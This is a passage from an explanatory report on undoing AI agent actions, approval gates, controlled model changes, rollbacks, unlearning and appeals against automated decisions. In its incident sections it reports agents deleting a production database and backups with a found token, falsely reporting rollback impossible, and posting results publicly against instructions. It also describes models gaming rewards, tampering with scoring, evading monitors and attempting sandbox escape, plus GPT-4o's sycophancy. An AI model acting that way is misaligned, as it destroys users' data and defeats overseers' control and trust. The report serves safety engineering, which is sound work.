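If the bank had accepted the payment, going back would have meant asking the supplier to return 3,000 euros, so it would have made more sense to finish. arc42's *saga pattern* calls such a step the pivot. The steps before it need compensations, and the steps after it must be designed so that the system can retry them until they succeed. Updating the asset register is well suited to this. A builder should generally put the hardest step to undo as late as possible, with only retriable steps after it.

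The compensations also need to exist before anything goes wrong. An ordinary database can recover from a crash using its log alone, but a saga also needs its compensating programs. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggested storing each program in the database by the time its step takes effect. For the invoice agent, this means that booking the carrier includes saving the exact call to cancel it. Asking the model to devise an undo afterwards is much riskier, because the model may have caused the problem.

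### Classes of reversibility

An approval gate could use this information before the agent acts, and two schemes published in 2026 label actions for that purpose. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts actions into four classes, while Waghmare and Sufi's scheme has five, from R0 to R4.

| What it takes to undo the action | Four-class scheme | Five-class scheme | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
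| Nothing, because nothing changed | Idempotent | R0, no effect | Read an invoice |
| An exact restoration | Reversible | R1, restorable | Reserve part of a budget |
| A further action with an acceptable result | Compensable | R2, compensable | Book a carrier |
| Human help, an outside process or open-ended effort | No separate class | R3, hard to recover | Change who may use the bank account |
| No remedy exists, or its cost is prohibitive | Irreversible | R4, irreversible | Send the supplier list to a stranger |

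"Idempotent" is a confusing name for the first class. Engineers normally use it for an action that has no further effect when repeated, such as marking a supplier as blocked. That action changes the record, so it would count as reversible under the four-class scheme.

R1 requires that somebody has recorded the earlier state in full, that the agent already has the authority to restore it, and that no outsider has seen or acted on the change. An audit log meets only the first requirement.

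The schemes classify sent messages differently. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi class deliberately sending content to an outsider as R4 because nobody can make the recipient forget it. The stricter view seems right for a confidential document, but taken literally, it would put a routine purchase order in the same class as a leak. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that this boundary needs clearer guidance.

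These classes don't measure harm. A duplicate payment of 400,000 euros to an honest supplier may be compensable, but the firm that paid it could still run out of cash before the refund arrives.

### Testing the R0 to R4 labels

Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside software. Of these, 333 change nothing and were labelled R0. Of the 203 tools that change something, 115 were R4 and only 31 were R1. Some labels depend on the details of the call, and an unrecognised call counts as R4. By default, the gate refers any call labelled R2 or higher to a person.

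MCP already lets a tool's maker attach hints such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi could translate these hints into classes for 481 tools and compare them with their own labels. The hints and labels differed for 118 tools, or 24.5%. For 61 of those tools, the difference changed whether the gate would ask a person for approval. Using the hints, the gate would have let through 20 tools that required approval under the labels, and asked for approval for 41 that did not. The hints also cannot mark an action as compensable.

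This comparison doesn't show which source is right, and there are reasons to doubt the labels. Waghmare and Sufi drafted them with AI help. Sufi then re-rated 148 of the tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions in batches, and matched the original label only 75 times. Of the other 73 ratings, 67 were stricter. A builder can use the list as a first draft, but should check any tool labelled R0 or R1 before letting an agent use it without approval.

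They also replayed 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to see where a gate would have paused the agent. In 29 runs, they could link a successful attack to a particular action. A simple rule that asks for approval before every write would have caught 18 of these actions. The full gate, which also tracks whether the agent has read data it could then send out, would have caught all 29. It would have interrupted the 1,209 harmless runs nine more times than the simple rule. But all 11 extra catches came from treating visits to web pages as a possible way to leak data. A replay also can't show what people would have done when the gate asked them.

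The recovery tests are more useful to a builder because they ran real undo procedures. In one, an agent edited a text file and then a colleague edited a different paragraph. Waghmare and Sufi tried three ways to undo the agent's edit, each on four versions of the file:

| Undo procedure | Colleague edited another paragraph | Colleague edited the same line |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the saved copy | Erased the colleague's work | Erased the colleague's work |
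| Restore only if nobody has changed the file since | Left the file alone for a person to decide | Left the file alone for a person to decide |
| Merge the saved copy with the later changes | Removed only the agent's edit | Left the file alone for a person to decide |

Databases had the same problem. After an agent created a table and someone else added a row to it, undoing the agent's action by deleting the table also destroyed that row. The database then matched its state before the agent acted, so a test that only compared those two states would have passed.

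Some undo commands also failed in particular circumstances. A database's `ROLLBACK` command did nothing after an update because the update was already final. In Git, the system programmers use to track versions of their code, the documented undo for saving a change normally worked, but it lost the record of the merge if a merge of two versions was in progress. The tool's R1 label therefore holds only when no merge is in progress, a condition the label did not state.

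Even closing a browser tab can be undone in some cases but not others. When Waghmare and Sufi reopened a closed tab, Chromium and Firefox restored the text entered in a plain form, but Safari did not. None of the three restored unsaved text from a rich-text editor.

Waghmare and Sufi picked these cases to test particular claims, so the results do not give a general success rate for undo. The other person always made their edit before the undo began, and the tests did not cover crashes or expired backups, so real recoveries will probably go worse.

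### The reversibility ratio

Zhai and colleagues summarise how hard a task is to undo with a single number, the reversibility ratio. If A is the set of tools available for task T,

ρ(T) = (number of idempotent or reversible tools in A) / (number of tools in A)

Suppose the agent has eight tools for the chair purchase. Three only read information: the budget, the supplier's record and the carriers' prices. Reserving the budget and updating the asset register are reversible, ordering and booking are compensable, and a settled payment is irreversible. The ratio is 5/8, or 0.625.

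The ratio is easy to inflate. Adding ten tools for reading documents would raise it to 15/18, or 0.83, without making any purchase easier to undo. Zhai and colleagues also use the ratio to derive a lower bound, on average, of (1 − ρ) × n actions that are hard or impossible to undo in a run of n steps. This follows only if the agent uses all its tools about equally often. An agent that took 20 reading steps and made one payment would have taken one such action, but the formula gives at least 7.9. A firm would learn more by counting the steps in its own logs and weighting them by the money involved.

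The ratio works better for comparing two versions of the same set of tools. If the firm can cancel payments until the five o'clock batch goes out, the payment tool is reversible until then, and the ratio rises to 6/8, or 0.75. This fits Zhai and colleagues' main argument that a better model or planner cannot make an action easier to undo once it has taken it, because that requires different tools or a different order of steps.

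### Systems that undo agent actions

Only 27 of the 435 works (6%) in the survey by Ding and colleagues expose any of the three kinds of rollback, while 269 deal with retrieving stored information and 127 with updating it. Ding and colleagues think 6% is almost certainly too high for rollback of external effects, the kind that matters most to someone who has paid the wrong supplier. The survey covers research and not commercial software, so the share of firms that can reverse their agents' actions could be quite different.

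Two of the better-known designs, both described in *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), borrow from databases. SagaLLM has a model write compensating actions while it plans the workflow, then runs them in reverse order if a step fails. STRATUS, which repairs faults in cloud services, saves a checkpoint before each group of actions. A separate undo agent keeps a list of the system's actions and can reverse them, and STRATUS uses a severity score to decide whether to keep the changes.

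Kang and colleagues' system, POLAR, looks for a way to undo an action before the agent takes it. An expert specifies how to reverse each tool's effect and scores that reversal from 0 to 1, with lower scores for reversals that lose something, such as a cancellation with a fee. A sequence of reversals gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. POLAR blocks the tool call if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80.

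They tested POLAR and a simplified version of SagaLLM's method on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Across six models and three types of business, POLAR raised the average task score in 8 of 18 combinations and the SagaLLM-style method in 7. Two of the combinations show how much the results varied:

| Model and task | No safeguard | SagaLLM-style | POLAR |
|---|---|---|---|
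| Llama 3.1 8B, airline | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| gpt-oss-120B, shop | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

A plausible explanation is that the safeguards block a weak model's worst mistakes but mostly get in a stronger model's way. When a customer asks for something irreversible, the agent should sometimes do it. The scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, so a firm might accept a lower score to avoid one disaster. Still, all six models are weaker than the current best, and safeguards like these would probably stop a frontier model from doing a lot of legitimate work.

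Undo is also useful when the user has simply changed their mind. Zhai and colleagues' Revision Absorber goes back to just before the earliest hard-to-undo step that conflicts with the new instruction. If the firm wants a different carrier for its chairs, the agent cancels the booking and keeps the order. In 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3 and simulated tools, the method did about as well as starting from scratch and wasted 14.6 times fewer steps.

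Zhai and colleagues prove that returning to this point minimises cost, under some assumptions about costs. But the proof compares only return points, and the method undoes every step after the chosen one. If the firm switched to a different model of chair, the agent would cancel the carrier too, although the same lorry could have collected the new chairs. The published algorithm also compensates the oldest step first. Wherever later steps depend on earlier ones, a builder should instead compensate the newest step first, as a saga does.

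*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) is about what users know about recovery. Its prototype, TaskVM, marks each action as reversible, compensatable or irreversible, and warns users before a rollback about effects it cannot repair. In a study with 37 participants, the interface increased people's trust and their sense of control over recovery, although the researchers kept the agent's results the same. The labels are worth having, but a firm should not treat its staff's confidence as evidence that rollback works.

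### When undo fails

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, did this with one call to the hosting company Railway. The backups were also deleted. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (2026) reports that PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said they were on the same storage volume as the live data. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane wrote that the newest backup PocketOS could restore by itself was three months old, and that after 30 hours the company still did not know whether it would get the rest of its data back.

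After an AI agent deleted a company's entire database, Railway restored the data, apparently in full, by 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had spread to the backups and made them look unavailable, but that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. The agent had been working on an unrelated task when it found an access token for the whole account on the user's machine.

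Railway already had a 48-hour grace period for deletions, but it applied only on the company's website. A program that sent the same request directly, as the agent did, deleted the data at once. A Railway employee had explained this difference in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) to another customer who lost a database on 13 April. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the grace period to direct requests and also delayed the deletion of backups.

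In the Replit case, the agent wrongly reported that a rollback was impossible. PocketOS had the opposite problem, because its backups were gone when somebody needed them. A firm can avoid this by keeping a copy in a separate account that the agent's credentials cannot reach, and by regularly restoring that copy to make sure it works. Agents can also destroy work stored outside databases. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season that had taken months of work.

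Restoring a working backup can also do damage. Suppose the invoice agent corrupts three suppliers' bank details in the morning, and that afternoon the firm restores last night's copy of the supplier database. The three records are correct again, but every change the clerks made that day is gone, possibly including one that blocked a forger. It is safer to restore only those three records, and only if each still contains the value the agent wrote. If somebody has changed a record since, a person should review it.

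Compensating actions can also fail. Korth and colleagues hold that a compensation, once begun, must finish, because aborting it makes no sense. A database can keep retrying until it succeeds, but a supplier may never agree to a refund. If each of the three compensations in the chair purchase works 95% of the time, independently of the others, all three work only 86% of the time, which leaves one abandoned purchase in seven partly undone.

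Some of these failures come from the firm's other controls. If the stop switch withdrew the agent's credentials, the agent can no longer cancel the carrier, so the compensations need their own credentials, limited to cancellations. An approval gate that refuses unanswered requests can also leave a purchase half undone overnight. The approver can prevent this by approving the compensation together with the original action, for the same supplier and amount.

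Sending money out should still need a fresh approval, even when the request calls it a refund. Otherwise a forger could claim to have overpaid the firm and ask the agent to return the difference.

The agent must also be able to repeat a compensation safely, since it may crash after cancelling the carrier booking but before logging the cancellation. Giving each cancellation a fixed reference number lets the carrier recognise a second request as a duplicate. After a set number of failed attempts, the system should send a named person a list of the outstanding steps.

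### Delaying the point of no return

Until the five o'clock batch goes out, the firm can cancel a payment without asking the bank or the payee. Holding every payment for a day or more would give the firm more time to cancel.

The hold is useful only if new information arrives during it. The firm could email each supplier the payment amount and the last digits of the account, using the address it had on file before any recent change. If a forger had replaced the supplier's bank details, the supplier could then complain before the money leaves.

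The cost depends on the length of the hold. Suppose the average payment is 1,500 euros, so the agent pays out 3 million euros a day, and suppliers could borrow at 5% a year. Suppose also that the firm eventually recovers 60% of the money it pays out wrongly, so each wrong payment that gets through costs it 600 euros. The table also includes guesses about how many of the day's 20 wrong payments would be discovered in time.

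| Hold | Wrong payments cancelled | Loss avoided | Cost to suppliers of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until five o'clock | 2 | €1,200 | Almost nothing |
| One day | 8 | €4,800 | €411 |
| Two days | 10 | €6,000 | €822 |
| One week | 12 | €7,200 | €2,877 |

The second day of waiting avoids another €1,200 of losses and costs €411. The next five days together avoid another €1,200 but cost €2,055, so with these numbers the firm should stop at two days. It may be tempted to wait longer because the suppliers bear the cost, at least until they raise their prices or charge late fees. The firm can avoid most of the cost by having the agent process invoices two days before they are due, though this does not help with invoices that arrive late.

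A hold also requires approvals to last until the payments go out, instead of expiring at five o'clock the same day. The payment tool should repeat its checks at release, because in two days somebody could tamper with the queue or a clerk could pay an invoice by hand.

Some payments are urgent, but forgers often claim urgency too. An exception to the hold should therefore need two approvers, and the agent should not be able to shorten the hold itself. For deletions, the main drawback is that the data still exist during the grace period, which is awkward if a customer has asked the firm to delete their records or if the firm is removing a leaked password.

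## Controlling changes to the model and reverting them

Recovering a duplicate payment does not fix the model that made it. If a fault in the weights leads the invoice agent to pay some invoices twice, it will probably keep doing so until somebody changes the model or goes back to an earlier one. The change can also introduce new faults.

An office that revises its payment procedure has somebody check the new manual, tries it in one department and keeps the old one in case it has to go back. A model is harder to check. A reviewer can compare two versions of a manual or an ordinary program line by line, but two versions of a model may differ in billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers what the new version will do with a forged invoice. The review therefore depends almost entirely on tests and limited use.

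### One change to the invoice agent

Suppose the firm wants fewer duplicate payments and decides to fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further, on 3,000 corrected invoices. A controlled change could go like this:

1. Proposal. The team writes down what will change, why, and which results would make it abandon the change. It leaves the prompt and the harness alone, so that any new fault has one likely cause.
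2. Evidence. The team runs the old and new versions on the same faulty test invoices and on several thousand good ones. Training against duplicates could make the agent reject a customer's legitimate repeat order.
3. Review. Somebody outside the team examines the results and can refuse the change.
4. Staged release. The new version handles 100 of the 2,000 invoices a day, and the old version handles the rest.
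5. Watch period. For ten working days, a clerk checks every payment the new version makes.
6. Reversal. The firm keeps the old version ready to run, along with its prompt, and has practised switching back.

Even such a small change needs a ten-day test, because a shorter one could easily miss a worse version. Suppose the new version gets 2% of payments wrong instead of 1%. The firm doesn't want to reject many versions that are no worse than the old one, so it sets the limit at a number of errors that the old version would reach only about 5% of the time. After two days, or 200 payments, that limit is five errors, and the worse version has a 37% chance of reaching it. After ten days, the limit is 16 errors, and the chance is 84%.

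A small release is most useful when errors take a long time to discover. If the firm relied on supplier complaints instead of a clerk, and the first complaint took five working days to arrive, a full release would cause 100 extra wrong payments in that time, while a release to 100 invoices a day would cause five.

A firm that rents its model may have no say in when the model changes. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain, reviewed how those firms manage changes to their technology. Its report, *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), found that most firms in the sample did not track changes made by outside suppliers, although such changes caused 22% of the incidents at those suppliers. The invoice firm should ask for a contract that lets it stay on a fixed version, and then treat each update from the vendor as a proposal.

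### Safety cases and release reviews

The reviewer in step 3 needs a safety case as well as test results. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For the fine-tuned agent, the main claim might be that it will lose the firm no more than 10,000 euros a month. Supporting that claim would require separate evidence that errors are rare, that the approval gate stops most of the large ones, and that the bank's hourly limit caps losses from the rest.

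This arrangement gives a reviewer something specific to challenge. Okafor might accept the bank's limit but point out that the test forgeries are all two years old. The context also matters, because an argument about an agent that pays existing suppliers does not apply to one that can add new suppliers.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and its weights are adjusted based on the score for each attempt.) OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration. It concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because models become complex in new ways at each level of capability.

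Two months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out how the company handles a model from training to release. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), describes three stages. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and the review covers both the model and its safeguards.

| Stage | How people use the model | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
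|---|---|---|
| Research | Training, tests and research inside isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff use it for real work outside the isolation | The model's own behaviour, automatic filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | Individuals and organisations use it widely | The model's own behaviour, automatic filters and later investigation of misuse |

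The move to staff use is a big step because it gives the model access to the internet and to OpenAI's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. Evidence that the sandbox contains the model is much less useful once the model works outside it. Before this step, OpenAI therefore tests how the model behaves and how easy it is to monitor, partly by replaying records of earlier coding work. Before public release, it runs more tests, brings in outside testers for its most capable models, and reviews the alerts from staff use. If the evidence is inadequate, the company may stop training or withhold the release.

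An approval can also go out of date. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* requires a written justification for accepting a model's risks, including the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold. Further training that changes the model's capabilities, a new integration that raises the risk or a serious incident can each prompt a reassessment. A small firm could easily copy this practice. For example, Okafor's approval could state that it lapses if the agent gains the power to add suppliers.

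Independence is harder to arrange. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leadership decides whether to deploy a model. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. In November 2026 the company also began giving outside assessors from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to its models and safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The arrangement has rules on conflicts of interest and disputes. This should make the evidence more trustworthy, although evaluating a model gives the assessors less power than they would have if they could block its release.

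### Anthropic's freeze on training environments

A developer can also change a model indirectly, by changing what it trains on. In reinforcement learning, the model is trained in environments, each with a task and a program that scores the model's attempt. If the scoring program has a loophole, the model can learn to look for loopholes.

To test how much flawed training environments matter, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real environments that models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its sandbox, tampered with its own scoring and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. The experiment used a far higher concentration of bad environments than a normal training run would, and another model simulated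 all the tool calls. The results are still a strong reason to control environments as carefully as the model itself.

By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to rule on each flag, and reviewers could not keep up with the faults. In April, during its month-long freeze on changes to these environments, the company flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems ranging from exploitable scoring to broken tasks. The teams that owned them used the freeze to test and fix them, and each fixed environment had to pass a rebuilt review before it could enter another training run.

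Re-certification reversed the burden of proof. Previously, a flagged environment could stay in training once a reviewer decided that the flag was false, but under re-certification a faulty environment stayed out until somebody had shown that it was fixed. This matters because wrongly excluding an environment only deprives the run of one task for a few days, while wrongly admitting one gives the model thousands of chances to practise cheating.

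Human review was the weak point, because reviewers had dismissed some valid flags as false alarms. Anthropic has not said how many, and it acknowledges that its monitors miss some flawed environments. A month-long freeze can clear a backlog, but the backlog will return if production again outpaces review.

### Evidence on approval boards

After a bad release, a firm will be tempted to set up a committee. Software companies have long used change advisory boards, groups of managers and specialists who approve other people's changes. DORA, a research programme on software delivery now part of Google Cloud, compared these boards with lighter methods in a survey of people who work in software.

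DORA's *Accelerate* (2019) found that respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers if an outside board or a senior manager had to approve significant changes. Part of this is almost true by definition, because DORA's measure of performance includes speed and board approval takes time. More importantly, DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes. In one sentence, DORA describes heavyweight approval as "negatively correlated with change failure rates", which would literally mean fewer failures with heavyweight approval, but this contradicts the surrounding text and is probably a slip.

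DORA's explanation is that slow approval leads teams to save up changes and release them in large batches, which are riskier and make faults harder to diagnose, and the data supported this. DORA recommends that a colleague on the same team review each change, with automated tests to catch faults early. This still separates duties, because nobody can release their own work alone. The board still helps coordinate teams and decide trade-offs, such as whether to accept more risk for an earlier launch.

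The FCA's review used records of more than a million changes that financial firms made in 2019. Boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms they rejected none all year. As with Claude Code's permission prompts, a high approval rate alone is weak evidence of lax review, since about 96% of major changes caused no incident. But 3.8% of major changes did cause one, compared with 1.6% of all changes, and a board that rejects nothing can't prevent incidents by blocking risky changes.

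The FCA also found that firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year had fewer incidents, as did firms that released smaller changes more often. So the evidence does not support doing without a process. Both studies are also correlational, and a bank with old, fragile systems may create a board because its changes keep failing.

Only part of this applies to AI models. Peer review works for software largely because a colleague can read the change, but nobody can read a change to a model's weights. Developers therefore have to rely more on automated tests, which find only the problems somebody thought to test for. Software failures also tend to be obvious, such as a website going down, whereas a model that has become worse in some respect may get better ratings from its users. Both studies measured ordinary failures, so they provide little evidence about rare disasters.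 Developers can release prompt changes one at a time, but they cannot easily divide a long training run into small, separate changes.

The finding about volume probably does apply to model changes. Google Cloud (2025) reports that AI adoption by software teams is still associated with less stable delivery, and argues that a growing number of changes leads to instability when testing and other controls are weak. Those teams were using AI to write software, not changing models, but Anthropic's backlog of environments is much the same problem.

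The invoice firm could reasonably allow routine changes to the prompt once a colleague has approved them and they have passed a set of tests. An independent reviewer should decide on any change that removes a safeguard or gives the agent new powers. That reviewer needs enough time to examine the evidence and few enough cases that refusing a change is a realistic option.

### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

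On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in its chatbot ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*).

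The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so training on their ratings probably made the problem worse.

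Before the release, OpenAI had several kinds of evidence:

- Its standard tests of behaviour generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

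OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on the testers' doubts. It released the update because of positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The trial was a poor check on this fault because it was not independent of the training. The training had rewarded the model for getting thumbs-up ratings, and the trial used those ratings, among other measures, to judge it, so a model that had learned to please people would do well in both. The testers were more independent, but they lacked the authority to stop the release. OpenAI's safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and a vague objection about the model's personality did not count as a reason to stop.

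The testers turned out to be right about this update, but OpenAI has not said how often they feel uneasy about one that turns out to be fine. A company that stopped every update that made testers uneasy might release very little. A smaller step would have been to delay the update for a few days, ask the testers what felt off, and write a test for it.

The reversal was fairly quick once OpenAI recognised the problem:

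| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI began the release |
| Friday 25 April | It completed the release and began watching early use |
| Sunday 27 April | The problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation |
| Monday 28 April | It began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

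The new prompt reduced much of the harm within hours, and the slower rollback removed its source. OpenAI spread the rollback over a day to keep the service stable, so anyone planning a reversal should test in advance how long one takes.

OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the user trials look good. It also added tests for sycophancy. These measures do not fix another problem with releasing the changes together, which is that OpenAI could say only that each "may have played a part".

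OpenAI's tests missed a problem again in 2026, but far fewer people were exposed. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods, which a limited group of staff used under monitoring. The model worked around restrictions in ways that none of the pre-release tests had captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to retain its instructions better over long tasks, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions.

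Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. This was a fairly easy test, since OpenAI had built the safeguards in response to failures like these. Monitoring after access resumed provides better evidence. By July, it had found no serious circumvention in several weeks.

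### Going back three days in training

Developers can also revert a model before it has any users. In February 2026, while training Claude Mythos Preview with reinforcement learning, Anthropic noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some environments had mentioned a reviewer, but the model was now writing these notes in tasks that did not. It was also adding excessive disclaimers and caveats to score well on a reward meant to encourage honesty.

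Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from a checkpoint saved before the model had learned to write notes to the reviewer. It changed the environments first, because the same training would probably have taught the model the same behaviour again. Continuing the run and penalising the notes would have kept the three days of progress, but the model might have learned to stop writing them while still trying to please a reviewer. The notes were also how Anthropic had spotted the problem.

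To revert the model, Anthropic needed only a checkpoint from before the behaviour began. It did not have to work out which weights were responsible, but it lost everything the model had learned since that checkpoint, good and bad. Repairing a faulty model instead keeps most of what it has learned, but works only as far as the developer understands the fault.

Reverting a model discards less training if the problem is found early. Anthropic discovered only late in training that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, tended to exploit the way it was scored. By then, going back far enough could have meant discarding much of the run. A developer must also confirm that the older checkpoint doesn't have the same problem. If a habit shows up in one answer out of 200, the developer needs to see about 600 answers without it to be reasonably sure that it is absent.

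For the invoice firm, restoring the old model also brings back the duplicate payments that the fine-tuning was meant to reduce. The old version may also lack later security fixes. The firm should decide in advance which old faults it can tolerate for a week, and turn on extra checks for those when it switches back.

### Ways to repair a model

Sometimes there is no good version to go back to. Suppose the 3,000 corrected invoices included a forgery, and the model has learned that supplier 418's account ends in 9902. It had the right account, 3391, in its records all along, but it now sometimes "corrects" a genuine invoice to match the forgery. The firm could try several repairs:

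| Method | What the developer does | What it removes | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Trains again from an earlier point without the bad data | Whatever the model learned only from that data | The same information in other data |
| Fine-tuning | Trains further on examples of the right behaviour | The wrong behaviour in similar situations | The old behaviour in unfamiliar situations |
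| Editing | Alters selected weights to change a particular fact | The old answer to the question and close variants | Other conclusions that depend on the old fact |
| Unlearning | Trains the model to stop producing chosen material | The material in answers to ordinary questions | Often the knowledge itself |

An edited model might give the right account for supplier 418 but still wrongly name supplier 418 when asked who owns the account ending in 9902. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that editing methods succeeded about 39% of the time under realistic conditions, compared with about 97% in earlier evaluations, which had given the model parts of the correct answer as it responded.

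Unlearning has attracted more attention because it promises to remove personal data or dangerous knowledge without the expense of retraining. The main question is whether the material comes back. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025) by rounding the weights of unlearned models to fewer digits, which companies often do to save memory. When the unlearning method was designed to keep the model useful, models retained an average of 21% of the targeted material before rounding and 83% afterwards. Unlearning had apparently changed the weights so little that many of them rounded to the same values as in the original model.

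Deeb and Roger tried a different test in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They made models unlearn a set of facts, retrained them on some of those facts, and asked about the others. Since the facts were unrelated to each other, the retraining could not have taught the models the missing answers. It still restored 88% of the original accuracy on the other facts, so most of the information had remained in the weights.

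Leaving the material out from the start works better. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the subject, far more than models with safeguards added later. But they could still use the information if someone put it in the prompt. These experiments used models much smaller than today's best, so the exact numbers may not hold for larger models, but the difference between hiding knowledge and never having it probably will.

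The invoice firm should therefore go back to the model from before the fine-tuning, remove the forgery from the 3,000 examples and train again. A small fine-tuning run costs little to repeat. A company that has to remove something from a model's original training may find retraining far too expensive and choose unlearning instead. It should then retest the model after rounding its weights and after a little further training, and keep a filter on the output in case the material returns.

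### What a reverted model leaves behind

A rollback restores the earlier weights but does not undo the faulty version's effects on people and data. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI acknowledged that many people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Someone who quit a job because the model praised the idea may still be out of work after the rollback. People can also come to depend on a version and may see its replacement's more critical answers as a fault.

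Stored memories are easier to overlook. OpenAI found that memory worsened the effects of sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. If a flattering version of the model saved a note that a user's business plan was excellent, the restored version could read that note and repeat the praise. The invoice firm therefore has to restore the agent's memory along with the model.

The model's output may also have spread. OpenAI's long-running model found a better way to train small language models and posted it to a public code repository, despite instructions to post results only on Slack. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but others had already seen it. Six successive record-setting entries in the public competition cited it, including one by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7. The method was a real improvement, but if it had contained a subtle error or a company secret,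 withdrawing the model would not have recalled it.

A model's output can return to its developer as training data. If OpenAI trained its next update on thumbs-up ratings collected while the sycophantic update was live, those ratings would reward the same behaviour. The invoice firm has the same problem if it fine-tunes future versions on past payments, because the examples would include the faulty version's mistakes.

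The version field in the log lets the firm clean up after a faulty version. If that version handled 100 invoices a day for ten days, the firm can list those 1,000 payments, every memory the version saved and every record it changed. It can then keep all of them out of the next training set until somebody has checked them.

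## Reopening wrong decisions about people

Some of a faulty version's decisions will have been about people, who may know things that the firm's log does not contain. Suppose the invoice agent refuses to pay a self-employed plumber because the name on the bank account differs from the one in the supplier record. The agent treats the mismatch as a sign of forgery, but the plumber has recently married and changed surname, which the firm cannot discover by checking the log.

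Institutions handle such cases through appeals. An appeal starts with a notice that tells the person what was decided, why, and how to contest it. A reviewer then hears facts that the first decision lacked, and usually has some discretion, for example to excuse a late form from someone who was in hospital. A successful appeal can also change the rule for others. If the plumber wins, the firm should stop treating a new surname as a sign of forgery.

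| Part of an appeal | What software can do | What needs a person with power to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Send the decision, the reasons and the deadline, and detect returned letters | Find another way to reach someone who doesn't answer |
| A fixed record | Freeze everything the decision relied on | Settle a dispute about whether the record is true |
| New facts | Accept documents and re-run the decision with corrected inputs | Weigh conflicting accounts, or judge whether somebody meant to deceive |
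| Discretion | Show similar cases and how they ended | Make an exception, and answer for it |
| Change for others | Search for cases with the same features | Decide that the rule is wrong and replace it |

A model could draft a decision for any entry in the last column, and the draft would often be good. But the plumber needs to appeal to somebody who can order the payment, which a complaints desk that can only forward messages cannot do.

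### Michigan's MiDAS system

Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in 2013 to find and punish benefit fraud. In *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how a fully automated case worked:

1. MiDAS flagged a discrepancy between a person's claim and the wages that an employer had reported.
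2. It sent the person a questionnaire, with 10 days to answer online or 14 by post.
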